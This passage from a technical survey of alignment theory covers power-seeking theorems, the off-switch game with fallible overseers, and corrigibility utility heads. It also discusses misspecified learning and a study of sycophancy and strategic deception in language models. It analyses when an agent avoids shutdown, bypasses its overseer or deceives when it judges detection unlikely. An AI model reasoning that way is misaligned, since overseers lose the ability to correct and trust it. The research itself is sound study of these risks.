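Nayebi's other theorems cover agents that see only part of their environment's state. A single bet then shows which of two outcomes the agent treats as more likely, but not by how much. To find out, we can let it choose between betting on an event and entering each of several lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.01, the mean squared error is at most 0.0225, or a typical error of at most 0.15. This recovers the agent's predictions of what it will observe, but not necessarily the hidden workings of the environment.

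Low regret also requires memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance of happening after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent that cannot tell the histories apart wins its bets on whether the event will happen half the time on average, while the best agent wins 75% of the time. The first agent's average failure rate relative to the best agent is therefore one third, so any agent that does better must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

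### Do nearly optimal agents seek power?

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in fully observable environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, meaning they stay alive and keep their options open. In one of their examples, Pac-Man can go left and get killed by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders, and death is the best outcome in only two of them.

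Optimality matters here because it links the agent's behaviour to its rewards. If dying is optimal and we swap the values of death and the cherry, getting the cherry becomes optimal. Each reward function that favours death therefore has two rearrangements that favour survival. The word "most" refers to a count of such rearrangements, not to which rewards developers are likely to choose.

Suppose the values of death and the two ways to survive are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An optimal player then dies in one third of cases. In the worst case, an ε-optimal player dies whenever the value of death is within ε of the best outcome, which has probability 1/3 + ε − ε³/3. This probability reaches one half when ε is about 0.17, so most reward functions still lead to survival if ε is below that. With ten ways to survive instead of two, the threshold is about 0.41.

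Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality altogether. They consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into behaviour. The procedure is *retargetable* from death to survival if every setting that leads to death has some rearrangement that leads to survival. If each setting that leads to death has n rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two of them share one, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

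Retargetability covers very different kinds of agent. A player who rolls a die and goes to the ghost only on a one is retargetable, with n = 5. A player who ignores the rewards and picks one of the three outcomes at random is also retargetable, but a player who always goes to the ghost is not. Turner and Tadepalli expect useful training methods to be retargetable, because developers want to direct them to many different tasks.

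The greater generality makes the conclusion less informative. The random player survives two times in three, but this "tendency to seek power" involves no competence or persistence against obstacles. The theorem also gives equal weight to all allowed rearrangements. If developers mostly choose from the minority of settings that lead to an acceptable shutdown, the count doesn't describe the systems they build.

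Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed part of this gap in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

In an online exchange with Turner, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to the original focus on optimal policies. He argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that studying such policies tells us little about intelligent behaviour. He thought optimal policies and skilled agents were different kinds of thing, so it was misleading to treat one as an approximation of the other. He also doubted that the goals agents learn are distributed like reward functions, since training might, for instance, tend to produce agents that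 follow rules rather than pursue outcomes.

Turner initially disagreed, but later added a note saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring Ngo's advice had made his own work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems were interesting, but as results about utility functions that an agent uses in its own planning, not about optimal policies for a reward function.

Turner's earlier defence is still somewhat persuasive. We cannot predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but we can predict that he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. If people can easily see that most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, a much more capable agent with one of those goals can see it too. This argument assumes only that the agent is good enough to find an obvious improvement, not that it is perfect. The positive margins in the Pac-Man example support the argument.

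Ngo's doubt about the distribution of goals is harder to answer because it would apply even to a perfect agent. Making ε smaller doesn't help if training favours goals that are compatible with shutdown. Still, given the theorems, anyone who claims that a capable agent will accept shutdown has to explain what in its training makes those goals more likely than they would be by a simple count.

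## Replacing the ideal human overseer with a fallible one

An agent might accept shutdown because it is trying to serve a person who knows better than it does what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem along these lines for a human who never makes a mistake. Real overseers make mistakes, and how many they can make before the theorem's conclusion fails depends on how confident the agent is about what they want.

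### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot tries to maximise value for her and has three options:

- act without asking, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce its plan and wait, after which she either lets it act (worth U) or switches it off (worth 0).

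For example, the delivery cart could save time by crossing a customer's lawn. Crossing is worth +10 if she doesn't mind and −10 if she does, and the cart assigns an 80% probability to her not minding.

U⁺ is the positive part of U and U⁻ is the size of its negative part, so U = U⁺ − U⁻. A rational human allows the action only when U isn't negative, so waiting is worth E[U⁺]. Acting is worth E[U⁺] − E[U⁻], and switching off is worth 0. Neither can exceed E[U⁺], so waiting for a rational human's decision is never worse in expectation than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U. For the cart, waiting is worth 8 and acting is worth 6.

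### A human who sometimes decides wrongly

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability p, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)E[U⁺] − pE[U⁻]. If the robot expects acting to be good, its best alternative is to act. Subtracting the value of acting from the value of waiting leaves

E[U⁻] − pE|U|,

so deferring stays best only while p is at most E[U⁻]/E|U|. This is the theorem's margin. If the robot expects acting to be bad, its best alternative is to switch itself off, and the margin is E[U⁺]/E|U|. The margin is never above 1/2, the error rate of a human who tosses a coin.

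The cart's margin is 2/10, or 0.2. If it were 99% sure that the customer doesn't mind, the margin would be 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the margin is the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong, so the robot defers to anyone who errs less often than that. A more confident robot therefore needs a more reliable human. If the robot is certain of U, the margin is zero, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it will defer only to a perfectly rational human.

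The size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. If the cart assigns a 99% probability to a gain of 10 and a 1% probability to a loss of 500, the margin is 5/14.9, or about 0.34.

A robot that defers to a slightly fallible human loses little even when deferring isn't the best option. The expected loss is at most pE|U|, where p is the probability that the human errs. If the robot is certain of a gain of 10 and p is 0.01, the loss is 0.1. A small error rate therefore changes the value of deferring only slightly, but it can still change whether the robot defers, because a robot that always picks the best option will bypass the human for any gain at all.

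This isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let her switch it off. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose the cart is 99% sure that the customer doesn't mind when it should be 80% sure, and that she errs 5% of the time. It crosses the lawn without asking, which is worth 6 on average, although waiting would have been worth 7.5. An underconfident robot is safer but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

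Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any distribution for U and let the human's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. If she blocks good actions with probability p₊ and allows bad ones with probability p₋, a robot that expects acting to be good should defer when

p₊E[U⁺] ≤ (1 − p₋)E[U⁻].

For the cart that is 99% sure, this is 9.9p₊ ≤ 0.1(1 − p₋). Even if the customer stops every bad plan, she can block only about 1% of the good ones before the cart prefers to bypass her. But if she never blocks a good plan, the cart has no reason to bypass her, even if she misses nearly every bad one. A robot's willingness to defer is therefore poor evidence that its overseer catches mistakes.

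### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model of a fallible human is more forgiving, because she mostly errs when little is at stake. She is Boltzmann-rational, like the courier, and allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/τ)), where τ is 1/β, so a larger τ means noisier decisions. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

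σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope is the rate at which the overseer's probability of allowing the action rises with U. A correction occurs when she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they were random.

The condition for deferring simplifies to τ < σ²/(2|μ|). For positive μ, the robot believes an action worth −u is exp(−2μu/σ²) times as likely as one worth u, where u > 0. The human's odds of deciding wrongly about either action are exp(−u/τ). She is the better judge if her odds of error are smaller than that ratio, which is true for every such u when τ < σ²/(2μ).

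With μ = 6 and σ = 8, which match the mean and spread of the cart's original belief, τ can be as high as 5.3. A human at that limit wrongly blocks about 13% of actions worth 10. With μ = 9.8 and σ = 2, which match the 99% belief, the limit is about 0.2, and a human at that limit wrongly blocks less than 1% of actions worth 1. In both models, then, more confidence leaves a smaller margin for human error. In this model, halving σ cuts the highest tolerable τ to a quarter.

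### Rewarding deference directly

Since an agent loses so little utility by deferring to a fallible human, we could give it a reward for deferring that exceeds the loss. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi builds such a reward into the agent's utility function, which has five parts, or "heads".

| Head | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off | −1 or 1 |
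| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in the predicted chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 |
| U₄, caution | Minus the average change in how well a set of other goals can be met, compared with doing nothing | −1 to 0 |
| U₅, task | Ordinary usefulness | −B to B |

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each weight is larger than the next. The weights must also satisfy three strict gaps:

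- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c, where c is the size of the smallest nonzero penalty under U₄.

Theorem 1 covers a single round in which the agent and the human may each see only part of the situation. It states that an optimal agent always waits for permission, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact. Within those limits, the agent does its task as well as it can.

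The proof compares worst cases. With weights of 220, 120, 110, 100 and 1, and B = c = 1, an agent that waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails completely at its task still scores 9. An agent that acts without permission scores at most −109, even if it is truthful, harmless and completely successful. Replacing an unauthorised action with waiting therefore raises the score by at least Δ₁ = 118. The corresponding gaps are Δ₂ = 118 for replacing a lie with the truth and Δ₃ = 98 for avoiding unnecessary impact.

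This argument doesn't depend on the human's judgment, so the agent defers however often she errs. But deferring to her may not benefit her. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human always says yes, so an agent that meets every condition of Theorem 1 takes the harmful action.

To show that the human benefits, Nayebi adds two premises, *vigilance* and *caution*. Vigilance means that she always switches the agent off when her information makes shutdown the better option. Caution (here a condition on the situation, not the head U₄) means that immediate shutdown has a non-negative expected value. The proof that the agent defers therefore no longer needs an ideal overseer, but the proof that deferring helps the human does.

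The vigilance assumption is easy to relax in a single round. If the human misses a necessary shutdown with probability at most p, her expected loss from this is at most 2Bp, because no two outcomes differ by more than 2B in utility.

### Errors in learning and planning

Nayebi then allows two errors. The *learning error* ε_learn is the largest difference between the learned utility and the true one in any possible history. The *planning error* ε_plan is the regret of the agent's policy. For a single round, the probability that the agent acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

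(ε_plan + 4ε_learn)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

With the weights above and both errors equal to 0.1, the bound is about 1.4%. It is proportional to the errors and shrinks as the gaps grow. It is slightly looser than necessary because Nayebi measures planning error against the true utility. That error already includes any harm from optimising the wrong utility, so the proof would work without the learning term.

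Theorem 3 extends this to T rounds with a discount factor γ. An agent might now break a rule today to gain reward later. Let M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, which is the most that one round's utility can differ from zero. Everything after the current round can then change the agent's total by at most K = 2γM/(1 − γ), and each gap must exceed K. The probability of any failure within T rounds is at most the product of three factors:

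- the error, ε_plan + 4ε_learn/(1 − γ);
- the gaps, 1/(Δ₁ − K) + 1/(Δ₂ − K) + 1/(Δ₃ − K);
- the horizon, 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

The horizon factor grows exponentially with T. With the same weights and γ = 0.05, keeping the bound below 1% requires the following:

| Rounds | Largest allowed value of the error factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.0000000000003 |

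As with the cart that chose its own successors, late failures add little to the planning error because they are discounted. If the agent were instead within ε_plan of optimal from each round onwards, the horizon factor would be only T.

A discount factor of 0.05 is so low that the agent hardly cares about the next round, but the theorem doesn't allow one much higher. Δ₃ is less than α₄, and M is more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights. γ must therefore be below 1/9 for Δ₃ to exceed K. Nayebi suggests that values up to 1/3 can work and recommends clipping rewards for higher ones, but he doesn't account for the larger weights having to rise when α₄ does. Clipping the whole reward would also shrink the gaps. A more promising remedy is an agent that applies the safety heads afresh in each round and never trades them against later rewards, but the theorem is about a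 different agent.

The learning premise is also stricter than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes learning each head to a mean-squared error of ε, which limits only the average error, but the proof requires the error in the combined utility to be small in every history. Nayebi proposes practical signals for the heads, such as accuracy on factual questions for truthfulness, but these scores measure only average performance.

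Several premises are never relaxed. Every new agent that the first one creates must inherit the five heads unchanged, and the human must be perfectly vigilant. The multi-round guarantee of benefit to the human also requires an expected task utility of at least B in every round without a failure. B is the maximum, so every such round must go as well as possible, and even then the bound is non-negative only if the error is zero.

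Theorem 3 also bounds the gradual loss of human control, on a scale from 0 (full control) to 1 (no control). If no failure occurs, the probability that the loss exceeds 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96%. This bound is nearly vacuous, and it weakens as the number of rounds grows.

### An AI whose interests differ slightly from the human's

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, and a human who chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and she oversees. In the exact theorem, if the agent does better at some step by acting alone than by asking, the human does no worse either.

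This relies on two premises. First, whenever either player changes policy, that player's own value must change by the same amount as a single shared quantity, called a *potential*. Second, the part of the human's value outside the potential must not fall when the agent stops asking.

Both premises hold if the two players have identical rewards. Overman and Bayati also prove a version that replaces both premises with the assumption that the human's and the agent's total values never differ by more than δ. If the agent gains more than 2δ by acting alone, the human gains too. This is because their totals differ by at most δ whether the agent acts alone or asks, so their gains differ by at most 2δ. With δ = 0.5, an agent that gains 1.2 by acting alone leaves the human at least 0.2 better off, but if it gains only 0.3, the human could lose up to 0.7. An ordinary maximiser would act alone in both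 cases, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to make the agent ask unless it expects to gain more than 2δ.

If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, then δ is at most 2κ/(1 − γ), and acting alone can reduce the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this reduction is at most 4, while a reward of 1 per step would total 100.

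Overman and Bayati tested the game in a gridworld where the agent's original route ran through lava. The simulated human didn't know the agent's goal and, when she intervened, picked at random among the moves that avoided the lava. With shared rewards, the two learned to intervene at dangerous points, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. Violations also reached zero when the players had different costs. This is good evidence that an overseer can help without knowing the task, but the simulated human always recognized lava. In a second experiment, language models played both the agent and the human in tasks such as sharing access to a smart lock.

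### Several misaligned advisers

A user may also do well by consulting several AI systems, even if none of them shares her goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that her utility lies approximately in the *convex hull* of the systems' utilities, meaning that some weighted average of theirs, plus a constant, is within ε of hers for every action and every state of the world.

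They give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's utility reflects the patient's health, plus a bonus if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, each with its own sponsored system, and the bonus is 0.3. In the average of the three utilities, every drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, which the constant cancels, so ε is 0. If one company has no system, the best average of the other two gives their sponsors' drugs a bonus of 0.15, and ε is 0.075. If the best treatment may be no drug at all, ε is 0.05 even with all three systems, because they share a bias towards prescribing something.

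The first theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned system could always tell the user enough to identify her best action. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, and the user responds as well as possible. In any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own system, the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her.

To prove this, suppose that one provider switches to the most helpful way of conversing. Whichever provider switches, the user then takes her best action. In equilibrium, no provider would gain from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise either. That average plus the constant is within ε of the user's utility both before and after the switch, so her equilibrium utility is at most 2ε below what she would get from her best action.

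Collina and colleagues then replace the ideal user with a boundedly rational one. She reports her beliefs honestly and makes Boltzmann-rational choices from her utility estimates, with λ in place of β. With n actions, she loses at most ln(n)/λ by choosing this way. A perfectly aligned system now need only be able to bring her estimate of each action's utility to within some error η. She then loses at most 2ε + exp(4λη) − 1 compared with consulting that system alone.

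A more decisive user (with a higher λ) loses less to poor choices but reacts more strongly to small errors in her estimates. With ten actions, utilities between 0 and 1, and η = 0.001, the best compromise is a λ of about 24, which limits the total loss from noisy choice and imperfect estimates to about 0.2, in addition to 2ε. With η = 0.01, that limit rises to about 0.7, which guarantees very little. As λ grows without limit, the user becomes perfectly rational and the bound guarantees nothing for any positive η. The user's randomness helps in this proof because it prevents tiny differences in what she learns from completely changing her choice.

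In another version, the user tries all the systems and then deals only with the best one. Collina and colleagues prove a near-optimal guarantee for this version without assumptions about how information is distributed, but they still need the convex hull premise.

They tested that premise on three datasets:

- For 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, a language model with a handwritten prompt played the human. Up to 100 rephrasings of the prompt produced the misaligned systems.
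- For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the target was the average human rating, and 100 variants of a prompt again produced the systems.
- For OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, they compared individual people's answers with those of language models.

In every case, the best weighted average matched the target substantially better than the best single system. The best average can never do worse, because a single system is a weighted average with all the weight on one member. The ETHICS test is also easy, because rephrasing a prompt probably produces errors that partly cancel. OpinionQA is more informative because it uses real people's answers and existing models. But a better match on a set of questions doesn't give the theorem's ε, which limits the error for every action and state, including those where all the models share the same bias.

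## Replacing a correct model class with a nearly correct one

The premise that a user's utility is a weighted average of several AI systems' utilities is a form of realizability, the assumption that the class of models a learner searches contains the true one. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes this when it relies on a model of human choice, as do many guarantees for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning theorists have studied what happens when the class contains only an approximation of the true model. Their results range from a small extra loss to a search too long to be practical, partly because they measure the approximation error in different ways.

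### An almost linear environment

Suppose the delivery cart faces millions of combinations of road, weather, traffic and load. It can't learn about each one separately, so it describes every situation and action by d numbers, called *features*, and assumes that rewards and the probabilities of what happens next are weighted sums of these features. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) study an agent that knows the features but not the weights. It acts in episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm estimates the weights from past episodes and encourages exploration by adding a bonus to actions whose features it has rarely seen.

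If the environment is exactly linear, the total regret after T steps is at most √(d³H³T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The average regret per step therefore shrinks to zero as T grows, however many situations there are.

Real environments are rarely linear. Rain may delay the cart more in heavy traffic, for example, which a weighted sum of rain and traffic can't express. Jin and colleagues therefore let the rewards differ from a linear function by up to ζ, and the transition probabilities differ from linear ones by up to ζ in total variation. The regret is then at most about

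√(d³H³T) + ζdHT.

With 10 features, 10 steps per episode and ζ = 0.001, this bound allows an average regret per step of 1,000/√T + 0.1. After ten billion steps, the first term has fallen to 0.01, but the second is still 0.1.

More data can't remove the second term. Random noise averages out because it is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but the approximation error is the same each time the agent meets the same situation. The cart that ignored the weather, for example, keeps making 0.03 extra late deliveries a day on average, which adds up to 30 in 1,000 days and 300 in 10,000. A learner could avoid such losses by estimating every situation separately, but the features were meant to make that unnecessary.

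This result is stable, because the extra loss shrinks to zero as ζ does. But the bound is vacuous once ζ reaches 1/(dH), which is 0.01 in our example. The algorithm's exploration bonus also depends on ζ, so the guarantee requires the designer to know how wrong the model is.

### A good approximation that doesn't help

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, assume a weaker kind of closeness, in which every policy has some weighted sum of the features that is within δ of the total future reward following each action. They prove that if δ is above the order of √(H/d), finding even a moderately good policy can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H.

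The construction is a tree, which can be pictured as a building where the corridor forks 20 times and leads to 2²⁰, or about a million, rooms. One room contains a parcel worth 1, and the others are empty. A robot has a complete map but doesn't know where the parcel is, so it has to search about half a million rooms on average.

We now give every place in the building a random vector of length 1 as its features. In high dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, and about 11,100 dimensions are enough for a million vectors whose dot products with one another all stay within 0.1 of zero. At each fork, exactly one place lies on the route to the parcel. If we use that place's features as the weights, the weighted sum is 1 there and within 0.1 of zero at every other place on the same level. The features therefore allow an approximation accurate to 0.1 everywhere.

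But the robot would have to know the route to choose these weights. Finding one room empty rules out only that room, because the other locations remain compatible with an error of 0.1. A theorem by Wen and Van Roy implies that if the approximation had to be exact, the robot could find the parcel in a number of episodes polynomial in the number of features.

Adding features usually makes a better approximation possible, but it also lowers the threshold √(H/d), which halves when the number of features quadruples. More features therefore solve the problem only if the error shrinks faster than the threshold.

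Du and colleagues argue that the example isn't pathological, since almost any random choice of features makes this search hard. Their argument covers the features but not the reward, which is still unusual because the robot gets no hint until it enters the right room. They acknowledge that further assumptions about rewards could make efficient learning possible.

They also prove that finding the best policy can take exponentially many episodes even when the class contains it exactly. This holds even if the policy is a linear rule that picks the best action in every state by a clear margin. A learner that can watch an expert follow the rule needs only polynomially many episodes.

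Jin and colleagues' guarantee survives because total variation is a much stricter measure than the error in each transition probability. In one version of Du and colleagues' result, each transition probability is within δ of a linear function. With a million possible next places and the random features above, a typical error is only about 0.008, but the errors add up to about 8,000. Total variation is half that sum, so this environment is far from linear by Jin and colleagues' standard.

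### How much accuracy is cheap?

In the simplest setting of *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019), an agent must choose one of many actions, whose rewards are all within ε of a weighted sum of d features. The paper shows that by trying at most 4d ln(ln d) + 16 well-chosen actions, the agent can find one whose reward is within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. Neither figure depends on the number of actions available.

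The method is to try actions whose features are spread out as widely as possible, fit the weights to the observed rewards, and predict the rewards of the remaining actions. Each prediction is a linear combination of the observed rewards, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most √(2d). Each observed reward differs from the linear function by at most ε, so the prediction differs from it by at most ε√(2d), and the factor √(2d) acts like a condition number for extrapolation. The action's true reward may differ from the linear function by a further ε. Because the agent may overrate the action it picks and underrate the best one, it can lose up to twice the sum of these errors, or 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

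They also adapt the tree argument to show that much better accuracy can be very expensive. The table gives their bounds for 1,001 features.

| How close to the best action | Actions the agent has to try |
|---|---|
| Within 2ε | At least 19 trillion, for some sets of features |
| Within 3ε | At least 540,000, for some sets of features |
| Within 5ε | At least 74, for some sets of features |
| Within 92ε | At most 7,800, for any set of features |

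As the number of features d grows, the upper and lower bounds both put the error attainable with relatively few attempts at about ε√d, up to logarithmic factors. At 1,001 features the gap between the bounds is still wide, since with 7,800 attempts the lower bound rules out only errors below about 3.6ε.

The upper bound is consistent with the building example. With 11,100 features and ε = 0.1, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 30, while the parcel is worth only 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.5, ε would have to be below about 0.0017.

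For tasks with many steps, Lattimore and colleagues assume a simulator in which the agent can try any action in any situation. The loss is then at most a constant times ε√d/(1 − γ)². If the agent already had action values within ε of the truth, acting on them would lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), the same expression as for a slightly wrong reward. Having to learn the values multiplies this bound by about √d/(1 − γ), which is 1,000 for d = 100 features and γ = 0.99.

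Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem. If a learner is judged by its average squared error on examples like those it trained on, misspecification adds only about ε² to that error, with no factor of d. An agent that chooses actions is different because, like an agent that optimises a proxy reward, it tends to choose actions where the model is wrong.

### The approximation factor

These results suggest a general way to state a guarantee without realizability. The *approximation factor* is the error a learner achieves, divided by the smallest error that any member of its class could achieve. A guarantee then has the form

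error ≤ approximation factor × smallest error in the class + sampling error.

If the class contains the truth, the first term is zero. If it doesn't, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the misspecification, which the algorithm doesn't need as an input. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, want guarantees that scale automatically like this. They work out the best possible approximation factors for estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn from each state, using data whose states may be distributed differently from those the policy visits.

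Even with unlimited data, the factor can be large. Suppose a lorry earns 1 on its first day, in town, and then drives on the motorway forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and our records cover only the day in town. In every model in our class, being on the motorway is worth 1.1 times as much as being in town. The only values that fit the records are then 100 for town and 110 for the motorway, since 1 + 0.9 × 110 = 100.

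Suppose the motorway is really worth 111, so town is worth 100.9. The ratio is still almost exactly 1.1, and the best member of the class is off by less than 0.005 on both values. But our estimate for the motorway is off by 1, which is 210 times that member's error. No other method can reliably do better, because the records would look the same if the motorway were worth 109.

The factor is so large because the equation for the town's value is nearly singular: solving it requires dividing by 1 − 0.9 × 1.1, which is 0.01. Amortila and colleagues show that such near-singularity determines the best possible factor in several settings, and that no method has a finite factor when the equations are exactly singular. If the records cover every state and let us tell the states apart, the factor is 1. A guarantee can therefore depend as much on the data as on the model class.

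### When only a few features matter

A learner can avoid the factor of √d if only a few features matter, even if they aren't identified in advance. In *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, Du, Yang and Wang (2024) assume that the best policy's action values are within ε of a weighted sum of k of the d features. They give an algorithm that loses at most about 2Hε plus a sampling error.

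The algorithm keeps a list of candidate weights for every step and discards those that its data contradict. The obvious alternative, estimating the values of the last step and then working backwards, can compound errors. No method can estimate every action's reward to better than 2ε without trying nearly all the actions, and if that error doubles at each step, it grows by a factor of 1,024 over ten steps.

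The factor of H is close to the best possible. The lower bound uses a task made of blocks of T steps, each with a reward of ε hidden at the end of one path. An approximation with error ε can omit these rewards completely, so the agent needs a search exponential in T to find each one.

For a fixed k, the number of samples is polynomial in d, but it can still exceed 10¹⁷, as it does when d = 1,000, k = 2, H = 10, ε = 0.001 and both of the algorithm's precision settings are 0.01. Even with that many samples, the loss is only guaranteed to be below 0.62, when the total reward is at most 1.

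### Bayesian agents with no true hypothesis

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. If none of the hypotheses is true, the agent's beliefs normally settle on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.7. If it thought both equally likely at first, after 50 heads in 100 flips it will favour 0.4 by about 800 to 1. Further flips make it still more confident in 0.4, even though that hypothesis is false.

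An agent's actions affect which data it sees, so a bad action can produce the evidence that supports it. The economists Esponda and Pouzo call an action a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if it is optimal under the hypothesis that best fits the data the action generates. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models and also uses a weaker concept from the same economists, *rationalizability*. To find the rationalizable actions, we start with all actions and repeatedly remove those that no belief learned from the remaining ones could justify. Under standard conditions, any action that a Bayesian learner keeps returning to is rationalizable.

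The first case is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. An agent seeking approval can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. It assumes that agreement gets approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who is likely to approve of both.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of corrections 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, concludes that corrections would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects sees 90% approval and keeps correcting. Both actions are equilibria, and an agent that has agreed in more than 80% of its replies will drift towards always agreeing.

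If users approve of corrections and of agreement less than half the time each, taking either action makes the other look better, so an agent that remembers only recent replies will switch back and forth. Correcting the user is the only rationalizable action when users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

The agent's model is exactly right if the two approval rates add up to 1, so the departure is the distance between their sum and 1. Xu and colleagues' condition holds exactly when this departure is smaller than the approval rate for corrections minus the rate for agreement. With rates of 90% and 60%, the departure is 0.5 and the difference is 0.3, so sycophancy can persist. With rates of 52% and 51%, the departure is only 0.03, but this is still larger than the difference of 0.01. The agent then loses only 0.01 in approval by agreeing,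 but the user never hears the truth.

Xu and colleagues compare this agent with one that knows both approval rates and therefore always chooses the better action. This comparison can overstate the effect of misspecification, because an agent that modelled the two rates separately could also get stuck. If it always agreed, it would never find out how users respond to corrections.

The paper's second case, hallucination, adds an interpretation but no new mathematics. It uses the same equations, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement and a less fluent truth in place of correction.

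The third case is strategic deception. Honesty earns 10 for certain, while deception earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Deception therefore pays only if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. Suppose the true chance is higher, but the agent can only entertain a limited range of estimates:

- If its range is 0 to 0.1, it always deceives. Even if it is caught every time, its best-fitting estimate is 0.1, at which deception seems to be worth 80.
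- If its range is 0.9 to 1, it never deceives.
- If its range is 0.1 to 0.6, honesty is an equilibrium, but deception is still rationalizable, because an honest agent never gets evidence against an optimistic estimate.

The third result is less alarming than it sounds, because rationalizability only limits which actions can persist and doesn't imply that all of them will. If a Bayesian agent with that range kept deceiving, the evidence would eventually push its estimate above 0.45 and it would stop.

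### Experiments on language models

Xu and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families without retraining them. Each model made 50 choices in a row and could see the results of its previous ten.

The sycophancy experiment varied the approval rates for honesty and sycophancy. The models were reliably honest only when approval was high for honesty and low for sycophancy. Outcomes varied widely between runs when both rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low. This matches the theory, but a much simpler rule would also produce frequent switching when both rates are low. A model could repeat an answer after approval and change it after disapproval, without any belief about θ.

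In the deception experiment, system prompts gave the models one of the three ranges of belief. Models with the overconfident prompt deceived almost every time, even as the chance of being caught approached 100%. Those with the pessimistic prompt almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. With the middle range, deception became less common as the risk rose, but often continued when the risk was above 45%. The experiment shows that a strong instruction about risk can outweigh the evidence in a model's context, but not that training gives models such fixed beliefs.

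Xu and colleagues recommend designing agents that cannot form the beliefs needed to justify unsafe actions, instead of relying on rewards and penalties. In the deception case, this approach also has a margin, which depends on the stakes. If the reward for successful deception were 2,000 instead of 100, deception would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being caught was below about 0.95. The agent whose beliefs about that chance are limited to between 0.9 and 1 could then justify deception.

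### Hypotheses that leave some things open

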